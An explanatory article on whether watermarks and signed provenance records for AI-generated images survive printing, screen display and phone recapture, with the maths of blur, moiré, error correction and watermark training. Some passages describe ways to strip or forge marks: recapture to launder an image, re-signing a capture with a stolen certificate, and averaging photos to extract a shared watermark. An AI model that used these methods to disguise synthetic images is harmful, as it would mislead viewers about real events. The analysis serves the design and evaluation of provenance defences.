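# Do provenance signals for AI content survive printing, photographing and physical display?

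## What are provenance signals, and what would it mean for them to survive?

A provenance signal is any mark, metadata or stored record that lets someone check where a piece of content came from. Companies that run AI image generators now routinely add these signals. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has put its invisible watermark, SynthID, on more than ten billion images and video frames. According to OpenAI's help pages, images from ChatGPT carry a SynthID watermark and a signed record of their origin. OpenAI also has a public tool that checks uploaded images for both.

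A tool like that needs a file to work on, but pictures are sometimes printed. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, lists print among the channels through which synthetic content reaches an audience. When someone photographs a printed picture, the photograph is a new file, connected to the original file only by what the camera captures of the print.

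Suppose somebody asks an AI image generator for a photograph of a huge city-square rally that never happened. The generator marks the file, the user sends it to a print shop, and the poster goes up on a wall beside a bus stop. A stranger photographs the poster with a phone and posts the photo online. Somebody who sees the photo wonders whether the rally happened and uploads it to a verification tool. Which signals the tool can still find depends first on where the generator put them.

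### Four signals and where they sit

Signed metadata is stored in the same file as the picture. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, whose signed records are called Content Credentials, or manifests. A manifest records who or what made the file and any later edits. A digital signature makes changes to the manifest detectable, and a cryptographic hash called the hard binding ties it to one exact file. NIST compares the signature to notarization, because it proves that the signer vouched for the record, which may still be wrong.

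A printer turns pixel values into ink but does not reproduce the manifest, which stays on the print shop's computer.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes to an image's pixels that a matching detector can read. The simplest way to make one is to overwrite the last binary digit of chosen pixels, so that a brightness of 200 becomes 201. Viewers won't notice the change, but NIST warns that ordinary compression or scaling can erase it. Sturdier designs spread the pattern over the whole image. SynthID does this with two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. A printer reproduces the pattern along with the rest of the picture, as far as ink can, but tests have to establish whether enough of it reaches the stranger's phone.

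A fingerprint is a short code that a company computes from what a picture looks like and stores in a database. The company adds nothing to the picture, and later compares other images with the stored code. The poster therefore only has to look like the original picture, which it does. Gowal and colleagues point out that false matches multiply as the database grows, so a company may have to discard its entries after a set period. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that fingerprints of this type cannot recognise a component that two files share unless the files as a whole are very similar, including in angle, lighting and background. The stranger's photo also shows a wall, a bus stop and some sky, so a checker would probably have to crop it to the poster to have much chance of a match.

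A visible label, such as a logo or the words "made with AI", appears on the picture itself. It prints well and is the only one of the four signals that the stranger at the bus stop can read unaided, but it is also the easiest to crop out or fake. ChatGPT's pictures are not required to have one; OpenAI tells users to ask for it in the prompt.

These signals can support each other. A watermark may carry an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online store. If there is no watermark, a checker can search for the manifest by fingerprint instead. C2PA (2025) calls both the watermark and the fingerprint soft bindings. In principle, a checker could therefore use the poster to find the full signed record, even though the printer put none of it on the paper.

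### The routes a picture can take

Recapture means scanning or photographing a print or a screen, which produces a new file. Recapture methods differ enough that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

Print and scan is the most controlled process, because the scanner holds the sheet flat at a fixed distance and lights it with its own lamp. With print and photograph, the angle, distance and lighting depend on the photographer. With screen and photograph, there is no ink, and the display emits light from a fine grid of coloured elements. That grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor, producing bands of false pattern, known as moiré, across the image. *StegaStamp* (2019), which introduced a watermark for physical photographs, describes separate bodies of earlier work on modelling printers and displays.

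When a passer-by photographs a poster on public display, the way they take the picture can add to the optical difficulties of recovering a watermark. They do not know that the poster carries a mark, so they may tilt the phone, the poster may take up only a fifth of the frame, and somebody's head may cover a corner of it. Much of the research on recapture has been aimed at other uses. StegaStamp's watermark works as an invisible hyperlink, and a person who photographs a picture to follow a link has good reason to hold still and fill the frame. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) aims to establish which of several screens a photograph came from. Survival rates from controlled laboratory tests are therefore likely to overstate how well a watermark would survive on the street.

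Taking a screenshot differs from photographing a print or a screen because the image stays digital. A screenshot strips the metadata, since the operating system writes a new file from the displayed pixel values, but it adds no tilt, glare, blur or moiré. A watermark has to survive at most some resizing and compression. *TIACam* (Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong, 2026) draws a similar distinction between synthetic distortions, such as rotation or blur, and recapture by a camera, which warps the perspective, changes the lighting and adds sensor noise all at once. OpenAI's claim that watermarks can be more durable than metadata through "transformations like screenshots" is reasonable, but it is almost no evidence about whether a watermark survives on a printed poster that someone photographs.

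### Two ways to fail

The simpler failure is that AI content loses its mark. The verification tool then finds nothing in the stranger's photo, just as it would in an ordinary photograph of a real rally, so the user can't tell from the result that a mark was once there. OpenAI's developer guide also cautions that a "not_detected" result does not rule out another company's AI, so an empty result would not prove that a person took the photo even if marks always survived.

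This loss can be accidental. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish a watermark's robustness (its ability to survive changes to the image) from its security (its resistance to forgery and misuse). The print shop tests only robustness, but someone could also print and photograph the picture deliberately to remove the mark.

The other failure is that AI content gains a false sign of authenticity. Some recent cameras and phones sign what they capture; Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 among them. If the stranger has such a phone, the new file can come with fresh Content Credentials recording that a camera took the picture. That record is accurate, because a camera did photograph the poster, but a viewer who sees a picture of a rally with valid camera credentials may well conclude that the rally took place.

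*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, distinguishes provenance, which is the history of a file, from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents events in the world. C2PA agrees that its credentials do not show whether provenance data is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest claiming human authorship can be cryptographically valid even when an AI model generated the pixels.

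Young and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which an attacker strips the manifest and watermark from an AI image, takes a screen capture, and signs the result as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The stranger innocently photographs a fake with a signing camera and needs no stolen certificate, because the camera adds a genuine signature. If someone does this on purpose to obtain the signature, it is called a recapture attack.

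The same Microsoft study also covers the reverse deception, where someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that tools will report AI involvement. This is close to what writers on watermarking usually call "forgery", which means putting a generator's mark on content that the generator did not make. It is a real problem, but it does not depend on printing or photographing the content.

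### Detecting a mark and reading it

A watermark can also survive in part. Some watermarks, called zero-bit, convey only that a mark is present. Others also carry a payload, a message measured in bits, such as an identifier that leads to a stored manifest. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Gowal and colleagues treat detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate problems, and note that when several companies share one watermarking system, the payload distinguishes between them. For the poster, detection alone might establish that AI generated the image of the rally, but finding out whose AI it was, or recovering the original record, could require the payload.

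The usual measure of reading is bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the decoder gets right. Guessing gives 50%, so that is the floor. High figures can mislead, because an identifier with one wrong digit points to the wrong record or to none. If errors strike each bit independently, the chance of reading a payload of C bits perfectly is the bit accuracy raised to the power C. For 100 bits:

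| Bit accuracy | Chance that all 100 bits are right |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.003% |

Designers compensate for wrong bits by adding redundancy. They turn the message into a longer codeword, chosen so that any two valid codewords differ in at least d places. The decoder can then repair up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. The more bits are used for repair, the fewer are left for the message. Whether a bit accuracy of 90% on a photographed print is enough to recover the message therefore depends on the code, and it helps to know whether a published figure was measured before or after repair. The SynthID comparisons with rival watermarks use no error correction.

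A detector's false positive rate is how often it reports a mark in content that has none. The detector computes a score and reports a mark when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more worn and faded marks but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues set every system in their comparison to a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm per thousand unmarked images.

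A watermark can still be detected when its payload is too damaged to read. Suppose a checker knows which 100 bits to look for. In an unmarked image, each bit would have a 50% chance of matching, and the chance of 66 or more matches is about 0.09%. A photo of the poster that yields 70 correct bits would therefore count as marked at a false positive rate below 0.1%. But with 30 bits wrong, an unknown payload would be almost impossible to read without very heavy redundancy.

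The outputs of real decoders don't quite match coin flips, so Google's team sets its thresholds using actual unmarked images instead of the formula. The team also insists on a single threshold for every kind of damage. Testing rotated images at one setting and compressed images at another makes a watermark look sturdier than it is, because a deployed detector has to use one setting for every file, with no advance information about whether the file is a photograph of a poster.

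## What do printing, display and photographing do to an image?

Printers, screens and cameras each rebuild an image on their own grid, and each step damages fine detail the most. Any image is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes with different directions, strengths and spacings, and so is the pattern that a watermark adds to it. The distance over which a stripe pattern starts over, such as 8 pixels, is its repeat. Patterns with short repeats make up fine detail, which engineers call high frequencies, and patterns with long repeats make up coarse detail, or low frequencies.

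Suppose the picture of the rally is 1,024 pixels square, and the print shop turns it into a poster one metre across.

### On paper

The shop's software first resamples the picture, calculating new values for the printer's finer grid. On a printer with 600 dots per inch, each pixel of this poster becomes a square of about 23 by 23 dots. The software also converts the file's red, green and blue values into amounts of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. Inks can't reproduce the most vivid colours a file can specify, so two slightly different reds may come out the same, erasing any part of a watermark that lay in the difference.

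Most printers can only print a dot or leave the paper bare, so software imitates shades of grey with a halftone, a pattern of dots that covers more or less of the paper. Solanki, Madhow and colleagues (2006), in *'Print and Scan' Resilient Data Hiding in Images*, explain that halftoning algorithms push the rounding errors into high frequencies, because the eye hardly notices them there. High frequencies are an attractive place to hide a watermark for the same reason.

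Halftones can also barely represent faint changes. If a watermark raises a pixel's brightness from 200 to 201 on a scale of 255, the printer has to leave about 0.4% more of that pixel's square bare, or two of its 529 dots. Smaller prints have fewer dots per pixel. An earlier paper from the same group, *Modeling the Print-Scan Process for Resilient Data Hiding*, gives the example of a picture at 60 pixels per inch on a printer with 600 dots per inch. Each pixel then gets 100 dots, and the same change amounts to less than half a dot, so the printer can show it only as an average over several pixels.

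Ink spreads on the paper, an effect called dot gain. Dots that should cover 30% of an area may cover 50%, which darkens the picture, some tones more than others. The paper's texture adds a fine random pattern. Small irregularities in the printing process add faint horizontal bands, which differ between copies of the same poster.

Solanki and colleagues measured the overall damage by printing greyscale images on several laser printers, scanning them on a flatbed scanner, and comparing the strength of each frequency before and after. Lower frequencies survived better. Among the low and middle frequencies, weak components washed out while strong ones came through almost unchanged. The team did not test colour or inkjet printers, whose inks blur more, so the exact losses may not carry over to a colour poster.

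### On a screen

The picture could also appear on a digital billboard. A screen builds each pixel from red, green and blue subpixels, and its light output is not proportional to the values in the file. A typical monitor raises each value to a power of about 2.2, so a value halfway up the scale produces only about 22% of the maximum light. Cameras apply a roughly opposite curve, but that curve isn't matched to the particular screen, so the two seldom cancel exactly.

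Many screens also flicker too fast for people to notice. OLED screens usually control brightness by switching their light on and off rapidly, and LED panels light up in sections. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. If a phone takes 20 milliseconds to get from the top row to the bottom and the screen pulses 240 times a second, the screen pulses almost five times in that period, and the photo can show about five dark bands. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RIFLE*, photographed commercial advertising displays and call this flicker-banding. In severe cases, they report, the bands are nearly black and overwrite the picture, so any watermark underneath is lost too.

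Moiré has nothing to do with timing. The screen's grid and the sensor's grid act like two combs with slightly different spacing, laid one over the other. In some places the teeth line up, in others they fill each other's gaps, and the eye sees broad bands that neither comb contains. If the two spacings are p₁ and p₂, the bands are

p₁p₂ / |p₁ − p₂|

apart, which can be far wider than either grid, as *The basics of line moire patterns and optical speedup* demonstrates with transparent sheets of parallel lines. Suppose the lens projects the screen onto the sensor so that neighbouring screen pixels land 1.05 camera pixels apart. The bands are then 21 camera pixels apart. If the photographer steps back by 3%, the spacing shrinks to about 1.02 and the bands widen to about 51 pixels. Changing the lens can even make the pattern appear or vanish, according to *UniDemoiré* (2025). The bands are often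 coloured, because each camera pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and the screen's subpixels have colours too.

Watermark researchers usually simulate moiré with a simple wave. Tanvir and colleagues use

y(u, v) = x(u, v) + α sin(2π(f₁u + f₂v) + φ)

where x is the image, u and v are the pixel's coordinates, α is the strength of the bands, f₁ and f₂ set their spacing and direction, and φ slides them sideways. Vertical bands 21 pixels apart have f₁ = 1/21 and f₂ = 0. In this model the bands don't depend on the picture, which is about right for screens. When the researchers behind *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026) changed the picture on a screen and photographed it again, the moiré stayed largely the same. The model is less realistic about shape and colour, since real bands can curve and differ between colour channels. *NiMark* (2026) combines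 several waves with random directions, which allows more complicated patterns.

Moiré complicates watermark design because it turns a very fine grid into a coarse pattern. A watermark that avoids high frequencies to survive printing may still meet interference from moiré at middle frequencies. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that both moiré and flicker bands are concentrated in this middle range.

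A poster doesn't flicker, but photographing it can still produce moiré. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2020) notes that any scene detail close in size to the camera's filter grid can cause moiré, and a regular halftone pattern can be close to that size. In an aerial photo in *Stitched Panoramas from Toy Airborne Video Cameras* (2013), three roofs with identical corrugation show different coloured bands because they are at different distances from the camera.

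### Through the camera

When the stranger holds the phone at an angle to the poster, its square outline becomes a lopsided quadrilateral. For any flat picture, a formula called a homography describes the change. It moves a point (u, v) to

u′ = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + 1), v′ = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + 1)

The shared denominator makes the far side of the poster look smaller than the near side. The positions of the four corners are enough to calculate the eight unknown numbers.

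Poor focus and a moving hand then blur the image, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. If the neighbourhood takes in both light and dark stripes, they cancel out. If the stripes are much wider than the neighbourhood, little changes. For a standard Gaussian blur of width σ, stripes with a repeat of p pixels keep a share of their strength equal to

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

Fine detail disappears first mainly because blur weakens it most. The mildest misfocus that *StegaStamp* simulates is a blur one pixel wide. After that blur, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93% of its strength. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 73%, every 4 pixels 29%, and every 2 pixels less than 1%.

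Light on a street is rarely even. Half of the poster may be in shadow, and a lamp may leave a patch of glare so bright that every pixel in it is recorded as white, with no pattern left to recover. The sensor adds random noise, especially in dim light. The phone's software then sets the exposure and white balance and adjusts the tones. It usually also reduces noise by smoothing out faint, fine texture, which can include a weak watermark. Sharpening afterwards increases the contrast of the remaining edges, but it can't restore a pattern that the smoothing has removed.

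Finally, the phone usually saves the photo in a compressed format such as JPEG. JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 striped patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a step of 50, a pattern of strength 20 becomes 0.4, which rounds to zero. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, because viewers are less likely to notice when those are missing.

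### Why the steps do more damage together

The whole passage from file to photo can be written as a chain of functions:

y = C(N(B(P(G(x)))))

The operations apply from the innermost outward. G changes the geometry of the picture x, P changes its colours and brightness, B blurs it, N adds noise and C compresses the result. Printing contributes to several of these steps, since ink changes colours, spreads and adds a halftone. A screen may also add moiré. Researchers don't agree on the order. Tanvir and colleagues put moiré first and blur after noise, while *StegaStamp* blurs the image before changing its colours. Any single order is a simplification, because a real picture is blurred more than once and picks up noise from more than one source.

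A one-pixel blur reduces a watermark pattern with a 4-pixel repeat from a strength of 2 brightness levels to about 0.6. Without noise, a decoder could amplify the pattern to recover it, but when noise is added after the blur, amplifying the pattern amplifies the noise too. Noise alone would leave the pattern at full strength, and the decoder could average the noise away over thousands of pixels. Because averaging reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, the decoder needs about twelve times as many pixels to detect the blurred pattern equally reliably. JPEG compression may then round the weakened pattern to zero, though it would have kept the original.

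The distortions also affect each other, and Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real*, criticise simulations that just add up independent ones. For example, a short exposure tends to make flicker bands worse, according to *VDFP* (2026), but a long one gives the photographer's hand more time to shake. The 2026 study of moiré and flicker bands found that when a photo had both, running software to remove one and then software to remove the other failed. That study evaluated how the repaired photos looked and didn't test watermarks, but a watermark decoder has to handle the same mixture.

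### Counting the pixels

Distance limits what any decoder can recover. A phone's main camera has a view roughly 4/3 as wide as its distance from the wall, so a photo taken from d metres away covers 4d/3 metres of wall. If the photo is 4,096 pixels wide, each metre of wall gets 3,072/d camera pixels across. The poster is one metre wide and has 1,024 original pixels across that width, so each original pixel gets 3/d camera pixels across.

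To record stripes, the camera needs at least two pixels per repeat (the Nyquist limit), one for the light stripe and one for the dark. The finest repeat it can resolve is therefore 2d/3 original pixels, though the poster itself contains no repeats finer than 2 original pixels.

| Distance | Camera pixels per original pixel | Finest repeat resolved (original pixels) | Strength left in an 8-pixel repeat after a blur one camera pixel wide |
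| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 3 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 m | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 6 m | 0.5 | 4 | 29% |
| 12 m | 0.25 | 8 | 0.7% |

The camera cannot capture the finest pattern, in which every other pixel is lighter, from more than 3 metres away. It can in theory capture a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels from up to 12 metres, but even a slight blur almost erases that pattern at much shorter distances. Patterns too fine for the camera to resolve fade into a flat tone or appear as false, coarser stripes (moiré). If a website shrinks the stranger's uploaded photo to 1,024 pixels wide, every figure in the second column falls to a quarter, and a poster photographed from 3 metres is no better resolved than one photographed from 12 metres and kept at full size.

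A flatbed scanner takes far more samples of each original pixel. In a typical test, Solanki and colleagues printed a 512-pixel image about 18 centimetres wide and scanned it at 300 to 1,200 samples per inch, or between 4 and 17 samples across each original pixel. In an earlier paper, the group reported that the sheet is usually rotated by 3 degrees or less.

A phone held 30 centimetres above the same print would get about 3.6 camera pixels per original pixel, nearly as many as the scanner at its lowest setting in those tests. The phone's main disadvantages compared with a scanner are therefore tilt, shadows, shaky hands and its own image processing, rather than resolution.

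Resolution becomes a serious problem for a distant billboard. If the picture of the rally is 6 metres wide and the photographer stands 60 metres away, it spans only 307 camera pixels, or 0.3 per original pixel, and any pattern that repeats at intervals shorter than about 7 original pixels is lost. The billboard's size doesn't help, because its width relative to the distance is the same as that of the one-metre poster seen from 10 metres. An LED billboard may lose detail before it is photographed. If its lamps are 10 millimetres apart, it has only 600 across its width to show 1,024 pixels.

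### A pattern in the wrong place

Coarse stripes may survive all this and still be useless if the detector is misaligned with them. Suppose a watermark adds +2, +2, −2, −2 to each group of four pixels in a row, and the detector multiplies the image by the same pattern and averages the products. If the two line up, every product is +4. Shifting the photo leaves the pattern at full strength, but a one-pixel shift makes half the products +4 and half −4, so the average is zero, and a two-pixel shift makes every product −4.

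Small errors in angle or size are enough to cause this. Rotating the 1,024-pixel picture by one degree about its centre moves the middle of each edge by about 9 pixels, so a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels shifts out of alignment and then back into it between the centre and the edge. Matches in some areas then cancel mismatches in others. Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *CASIAL*, call this desynchronisation, and distinguish it from losing whole regions to cropping or covering. They write that a decoder that reads fixed locations can fail "even when the signal is still present".

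*SynTag* (2025) tested an existing watermark called Gaussian Shading. The detector found the mark in about 96% of images after heavy compression, noise and other damage that did not move the pixels, but in only about 2% after rotation, shifting, scaling or shearing. The researchers then added a second hidden pattern that reveals how an image has moved, and used it to correct the image before looking for the watermark. Detection rose to about 98%. They distorted files on a computer and used no camera, and their 30-degree rotation is more than most people would tilt a phone. Still, the results show that a detector can miss a watermark that is still in the image because the image is misaligned.

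Correcting the position of an image before reading its watermark is called synchronisation. With the poster, a checker could find the four corners and reverse the homography, unless somebody's head covers a corner or the stranger has cropped the photo. Even on a flatbed scanner, slight cropping is inevitable, and Solanki and colleagues found that it disturbs all frequencies about equally, so making the pattern coarser doesn't help. They were able to correct rotation without adding an extra mark. Most laser printers lay their greyscale halftone dots on a grid at 45 degrees, so the angle of that grid in the scan shows how far the sheet has turned. This works only if the scan is sharp enough to show the halftone. Even for a coarse newspaper halftone of 85 lines per inch, the phone in the example above would have to be within about half a metre of the paper.

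## How can an invisible watermark be built to survive printing and photographing?

To survive on the rally poster, a watermark needs a pattern coarse and strong enough for a camera to record, and the checker needs a way to align the photo so the detector can read it. Designers used to choose these patterns by hand. *JND-Guided Neural Watermarking with Spatial Transformer Decoding for Screen-Capture Robustness* (Qin, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that the resulting watermarks typically carried only 32 to 64 bits. Most designers now train two neural networks together, one to embed the watermark and one to read it after simulated damage from printing and photographing.

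### Training against simulated damage

The first network, the encoder, hides a string of bits in a picture by adding a faint pattern. The second, the decoder, estimates the bits from a picture.

Each training step starts with an ordinary picture and a random message. The encoder marks the picture, the simulation distorts it by a random amount, and the decoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each bit of the message. A formula called the loss scores the result. The training software then works backwards through the whole chain to calculate how to adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the loss. Over many steps, the encoder shifts to patterns that survive the distortions.

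Working backwards is only possible if a small change in the marked picture produces a small change in the distorted one. JPEG compression doesn't meet this condition, because it rounds both 0.4 and 0.41 to zero. *StegaStamp* therefore replaces rounding near zero with x³, which turns 0.4 into 0.064 and 0.41 into about 0.069. The results are still close to zero, but they differ.

StegaStamp's loss has four terms:

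L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

- L_R is the squared difference between the marked and original pixels, so it rewards small changes.
- L_P compares the two pictures with a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. It rewards changes that people are unlikely to notice.
- L_C comes from a critic, a third network that learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. It rewards marks that the critic misses.
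- L_M measures how far the decoder's outputs are from the true bits, and rewards a message that is easy to read.

The weights λ balance three terms that favour a faint mark against L_M, which favours a strong one. Raising λ_M makes the message easier to read but also makes the pattern more visible.

Training can stall if the picture weights and distortions are at full strength from the start. StegaStamp kept the three picture weights at zero until the decoder was accurate, then raised them gradually. It also increased the distortions from zero, with the change of perspective growing most slowly. In *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) likewise spent the first third of training on decoding alone.

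### StegaStamp's simulated camera and real tests

An earlier system, HiDDeN (2018), used this arrangement to withstand digital damage such as compression and cropping. Matthew Tancik, Ben Mildenhall and Ren Ng at the University of California, Berkeley, extended it to physical pictures with StegaStamp, which hides 100 bits in a 400-by-400-pixel image.

Their simulation moves each corner of the picture by up to 40 pixels, blurs the picture, shifts its colours, adds noise and compresses it. The ranges are wide, with contrast falling or rising by as much as half. The simulation doesn't include halftone dots or moiré. The developers assumed that a network able to handle a wide range of roughly simulated distortions would also handle a real printer.

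The decoder can only correct small errors of position, so StegaStamp needs a separate step to find the marked picture in a photo. Another network labels the parts of the photo that seem to contain a marked picture. Software then fits a four-sided outline around each part and reverses the perspective distortion to produce a flat square for the decoder. In the stranger's photo, this step would have to separate the poster from the wall and the bus stop.

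For the main physical test, the team watermarked 105 images and reproduced each on three printers and three screens. They photographed every version with a webcam, a phone and a DSLR camera, which gave 1,890 photos. The decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly on average. The average was 99.0% for phone photos of prints from a consumer printer, and the lowest average was 95.9%, for webcam photos of prints from an office printer. But some photos did much worse than average. When the DSLR photographed prints from the office printer, the decoder read at most 86% of the bits correctly in the worst 5% of photos.

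The team ran this test in a darkroom with fixed lighting and a camera on a tripod. They cropped the photos by hand, so the test did not cover the locating step, which they identify as the bottleneck in real use. They also filmed prints with handheld phones, indoors and outdoors. The locating network missed some video frames, but when it found the picture, the decoder regularly read more than 90% of the bits. A missed frame hardly matters in a video, because one good frame is enough, but someone who takes a single photo has no other frames to try.

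A comparison of training methods shows how much the simulation contributes. The team trained four versions of the system and tested them on prints photographed with a phone:

| Distortions during training | Bit accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Colour changes, noise and compression | 51% |
| Perspective and blur | 89% |
| All of them | 99% |

The first two versions did no better than guessing. In the same test HiDDeN reached 65%.

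The team also tested a rival system that had learned to simulate distortions from more than a million photographs of screens. It read 93% of bits from a screen but only 61% from a print. Rough, varied simulation worked better on a new medium than precise imitation of a single one.

### Repairing the wrong bits

StegaStamp protects its message with an error-correcting code. A very small code shows how the repair works. Suppose the message has two bits, and the encoder hides one of four five-bit codewords:

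| Message | Codeword |
| --- | --- |
| 00 | 00000 |
| 01 | 01011 |
| 10 | 10101 |
| 11 | 11110 |

Any two codewords differ in at least three places. If the photo damages one bit and turns 10101 into 10001, the result differs from 10101 in one place and from every other codeword in at least two. The software picks the nearest codeword, 10101, and recovers the message 10. Two errors can lead it to the wrong codeword. If 10101 becomes 10000, the nearest codeword is 00000, and the software returns the wrong message without warning.

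StegaStamp uses a larger code of the same general kind, a BCH code, with 56 message bits and 40 check bits. It recovers the message exactly if fewer than five bits are wrong. If errors strike independently, the benefit is large:

| Bit accuracy | Chance that all 96 bits are right | Chance that fewer than five are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 38% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.004% | 3% |

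The error-correcting code helps mainly when few bits are misread. A frame from the handheld videos with 92% of its bits correct is therefore strong evidence of a watermark, but its message is unreadable.

Errors in a photographed print cluster, because a patch of glare ruins one area completely. StegaStamp's encoder can spread each bit of the message over the whole picture, which is probably why the decoder still worked when the researchers covered part of a print, although they hadn't trained it for that.

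Longer codes follow the same pattern. *UniMark* (2026), a watermark for another type of image generator, lists a code that adds 63 check bits to 64 message bits and can correct up to 10 errors. Roughly half of the payload is therefore check bits.

### Choosing what to simulate

Later designers disagreed about how realistic the simulation should be. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) argues that StegaStamp's simple image operations miss many kinds of lighting and shadow. Its method uses 3D rendering instead and outperformed StegaStamp in many physical scenes.

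PIMoG, which Han Fang and colleagues published in 2022, is designed for photographs of screens and simulates only the four distortions in its name: perspective, illumination, moiré and Gaussian noise. Its designers considered the first three the most damaging in that setting and used the noise to approximate much of the rest. The approach takes little compute and is easy to train, and designers still use it. *NiMark*, from January 2026, trains on the same four distortions.

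Wu and colleagues tested how well this economy works by training one watermarking network with different simulations. They then photographed a screen from 30 centimetres away:

| Simulation used in training | Wrong bits, head-on | Wrong bits at 40 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIMoG | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| SSDS, a more detailed simulation | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| PIMoG plus a learned correction | 2.0% | 6.0% |

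SSDS, from *Screen Shooting Resistant Watermarking with Grayscale Deviation Simulation* (2024), also models how a screen shifts shades of grey. The extra detail helped, so PIMoG leaves out things that matter. Wu and colleagues' own contribution, a learned correction, helped more. They ran pictures through PIMoG's simulation, then trained another network to make the results resemble 900 real photographs of screens. These photographs were easy to collect because they didn't have to show the same pictures that went through the simulation.

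When the researchers added the learned correction to SSDS instead of PIMoG, the error rate for head-on photos rose to 5.0%. A simple simulation that covers the main effects may be a better base for learning than a complicated one. The camera was on a tripod and the marked images were only 128 pixels wide, so the error rates themselves don't apply to photos taken on a street.

Qin and colleagues focus on making the moiré realistic. Their simulation redraws the picture as a screen's coloured subpixels, tilts it, samples it through a simulated camera filter and tilts it back, so the bands form much as they do in a real photo. The resulting watermark carries 127 bits, of which 1% to 3% were read incorrectly across various distances, angles and devices. The 127-bit error-correcting code that UniMark lists could fix those errors almost every time.

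The same design finds the picture automatically. One network separates it from the background, and a symmetrical pattern in the red channel helps recover the position if somebody has cropped the picture. In digital tests, this worked with up to 75% of the picture missing. A similar method would help if the stranger's photo showed only part of the poster.

Designs for screens now also have to deal with attackers who collect photographs. Chen and colleagues describe a venue that shows one watermark pattern on many screens. An attacker photographs them, subtracts ordinary pictures and averages the results:

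R̂ = (1/K) Σ (marked photo − ordinary picture)

As the number of photos grows, the varied scenes cancel out and the shared pattern remains. The attacker can subtract this pattern to remove the mark, or add it to another picture to forge one. Chen and colleagues' system gives each screen a different pattern that carries the same message. After removal attempts, the decoder still read more than 90% of the bits on average, and on forged pictures it did little better than guessing. A company that put one fixed pattern on all its AI images would face the same attack, even if no screens were involved.

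Some recent designs, including NiMark and a system developed by Tanvir and colleagues, don't change the picture at all. The latter ties a message to features of the picture's content, and a checker needs the matching reference codes to read the message. For provenance, that makes the system closer to a fingerprint than to a mark the picture carries.

Nearly all of this recent work is about screens, so its moiré simulations are of limited use for a paper poster. StegaStamp's 2019 tests remain unusually broad because they covered several printers as well as screens.

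### Marks made while the picture is made

The pixel-changing designs described so far add the mark to a finished picture. An AI generator can also build the mark in as it creates the picture. The two main ways of doing this apply to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

An image generator can add the watermark as it makes a picture in two ways. One is to retrain the last part of the generator, which converts its compact internal version of the picture into pixels, so that every output carries the mark. The other is to hide the message in the noise from which the generator starts. This noise still looks random, but a secret key determines part of it. To check a picture, the detector runs the generator's process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares the estimate with the key. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides several copies of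 each bit in the noise, at different positions and scales, so that the message can survive the loss of some copies.

Marks in the noise needn't add any visible pattern, but they are very sensitive to position. In a typical diffusion model, each cell of the noise corresponds to a block of about 8 by 8 pixels, and neighbouring cells have unrelated values. If the picture shifts by one block, the detector compares every cell with its neighbour's value and finds no match.

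This is why, in the SynTag study, rotation and shifting defeated Gaussian Shading, which hides its message in the noise. Tree-Ring, another noise-based mark, was still detectable in about 55% of the altered images. It uses a pattern of rings, which look the same when rotated.

SynTag restores the alignment using the second hidden pattern, the tag, which carries no message. Its developers retrained the last part of the generator to add the tag. A prediction network estimates the homography from the tag, and software reverses it. The software then tries small adjustments, such as scaling the picture by up to 10% or rotating it by up to 3 degrees, and keeps the version that best matches the watermark.

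Reversing the estimated homography raised detection from 2% to 76%, and the small adjustments raised it to 99%. When the developers trained the prediction network without a tag, the average bit accuracy was 73%, compared with 94% with one.

Trying many versions and keeping the best match could also produce false alarms, because each attempt gives an unmarked picture another chance to match by luck. The developers checked 1,000 unmarked pictures, and even the best attempts matched less than 80% of the bits, so they could set the threshold at 80% and still detect almost all the marked pictures.

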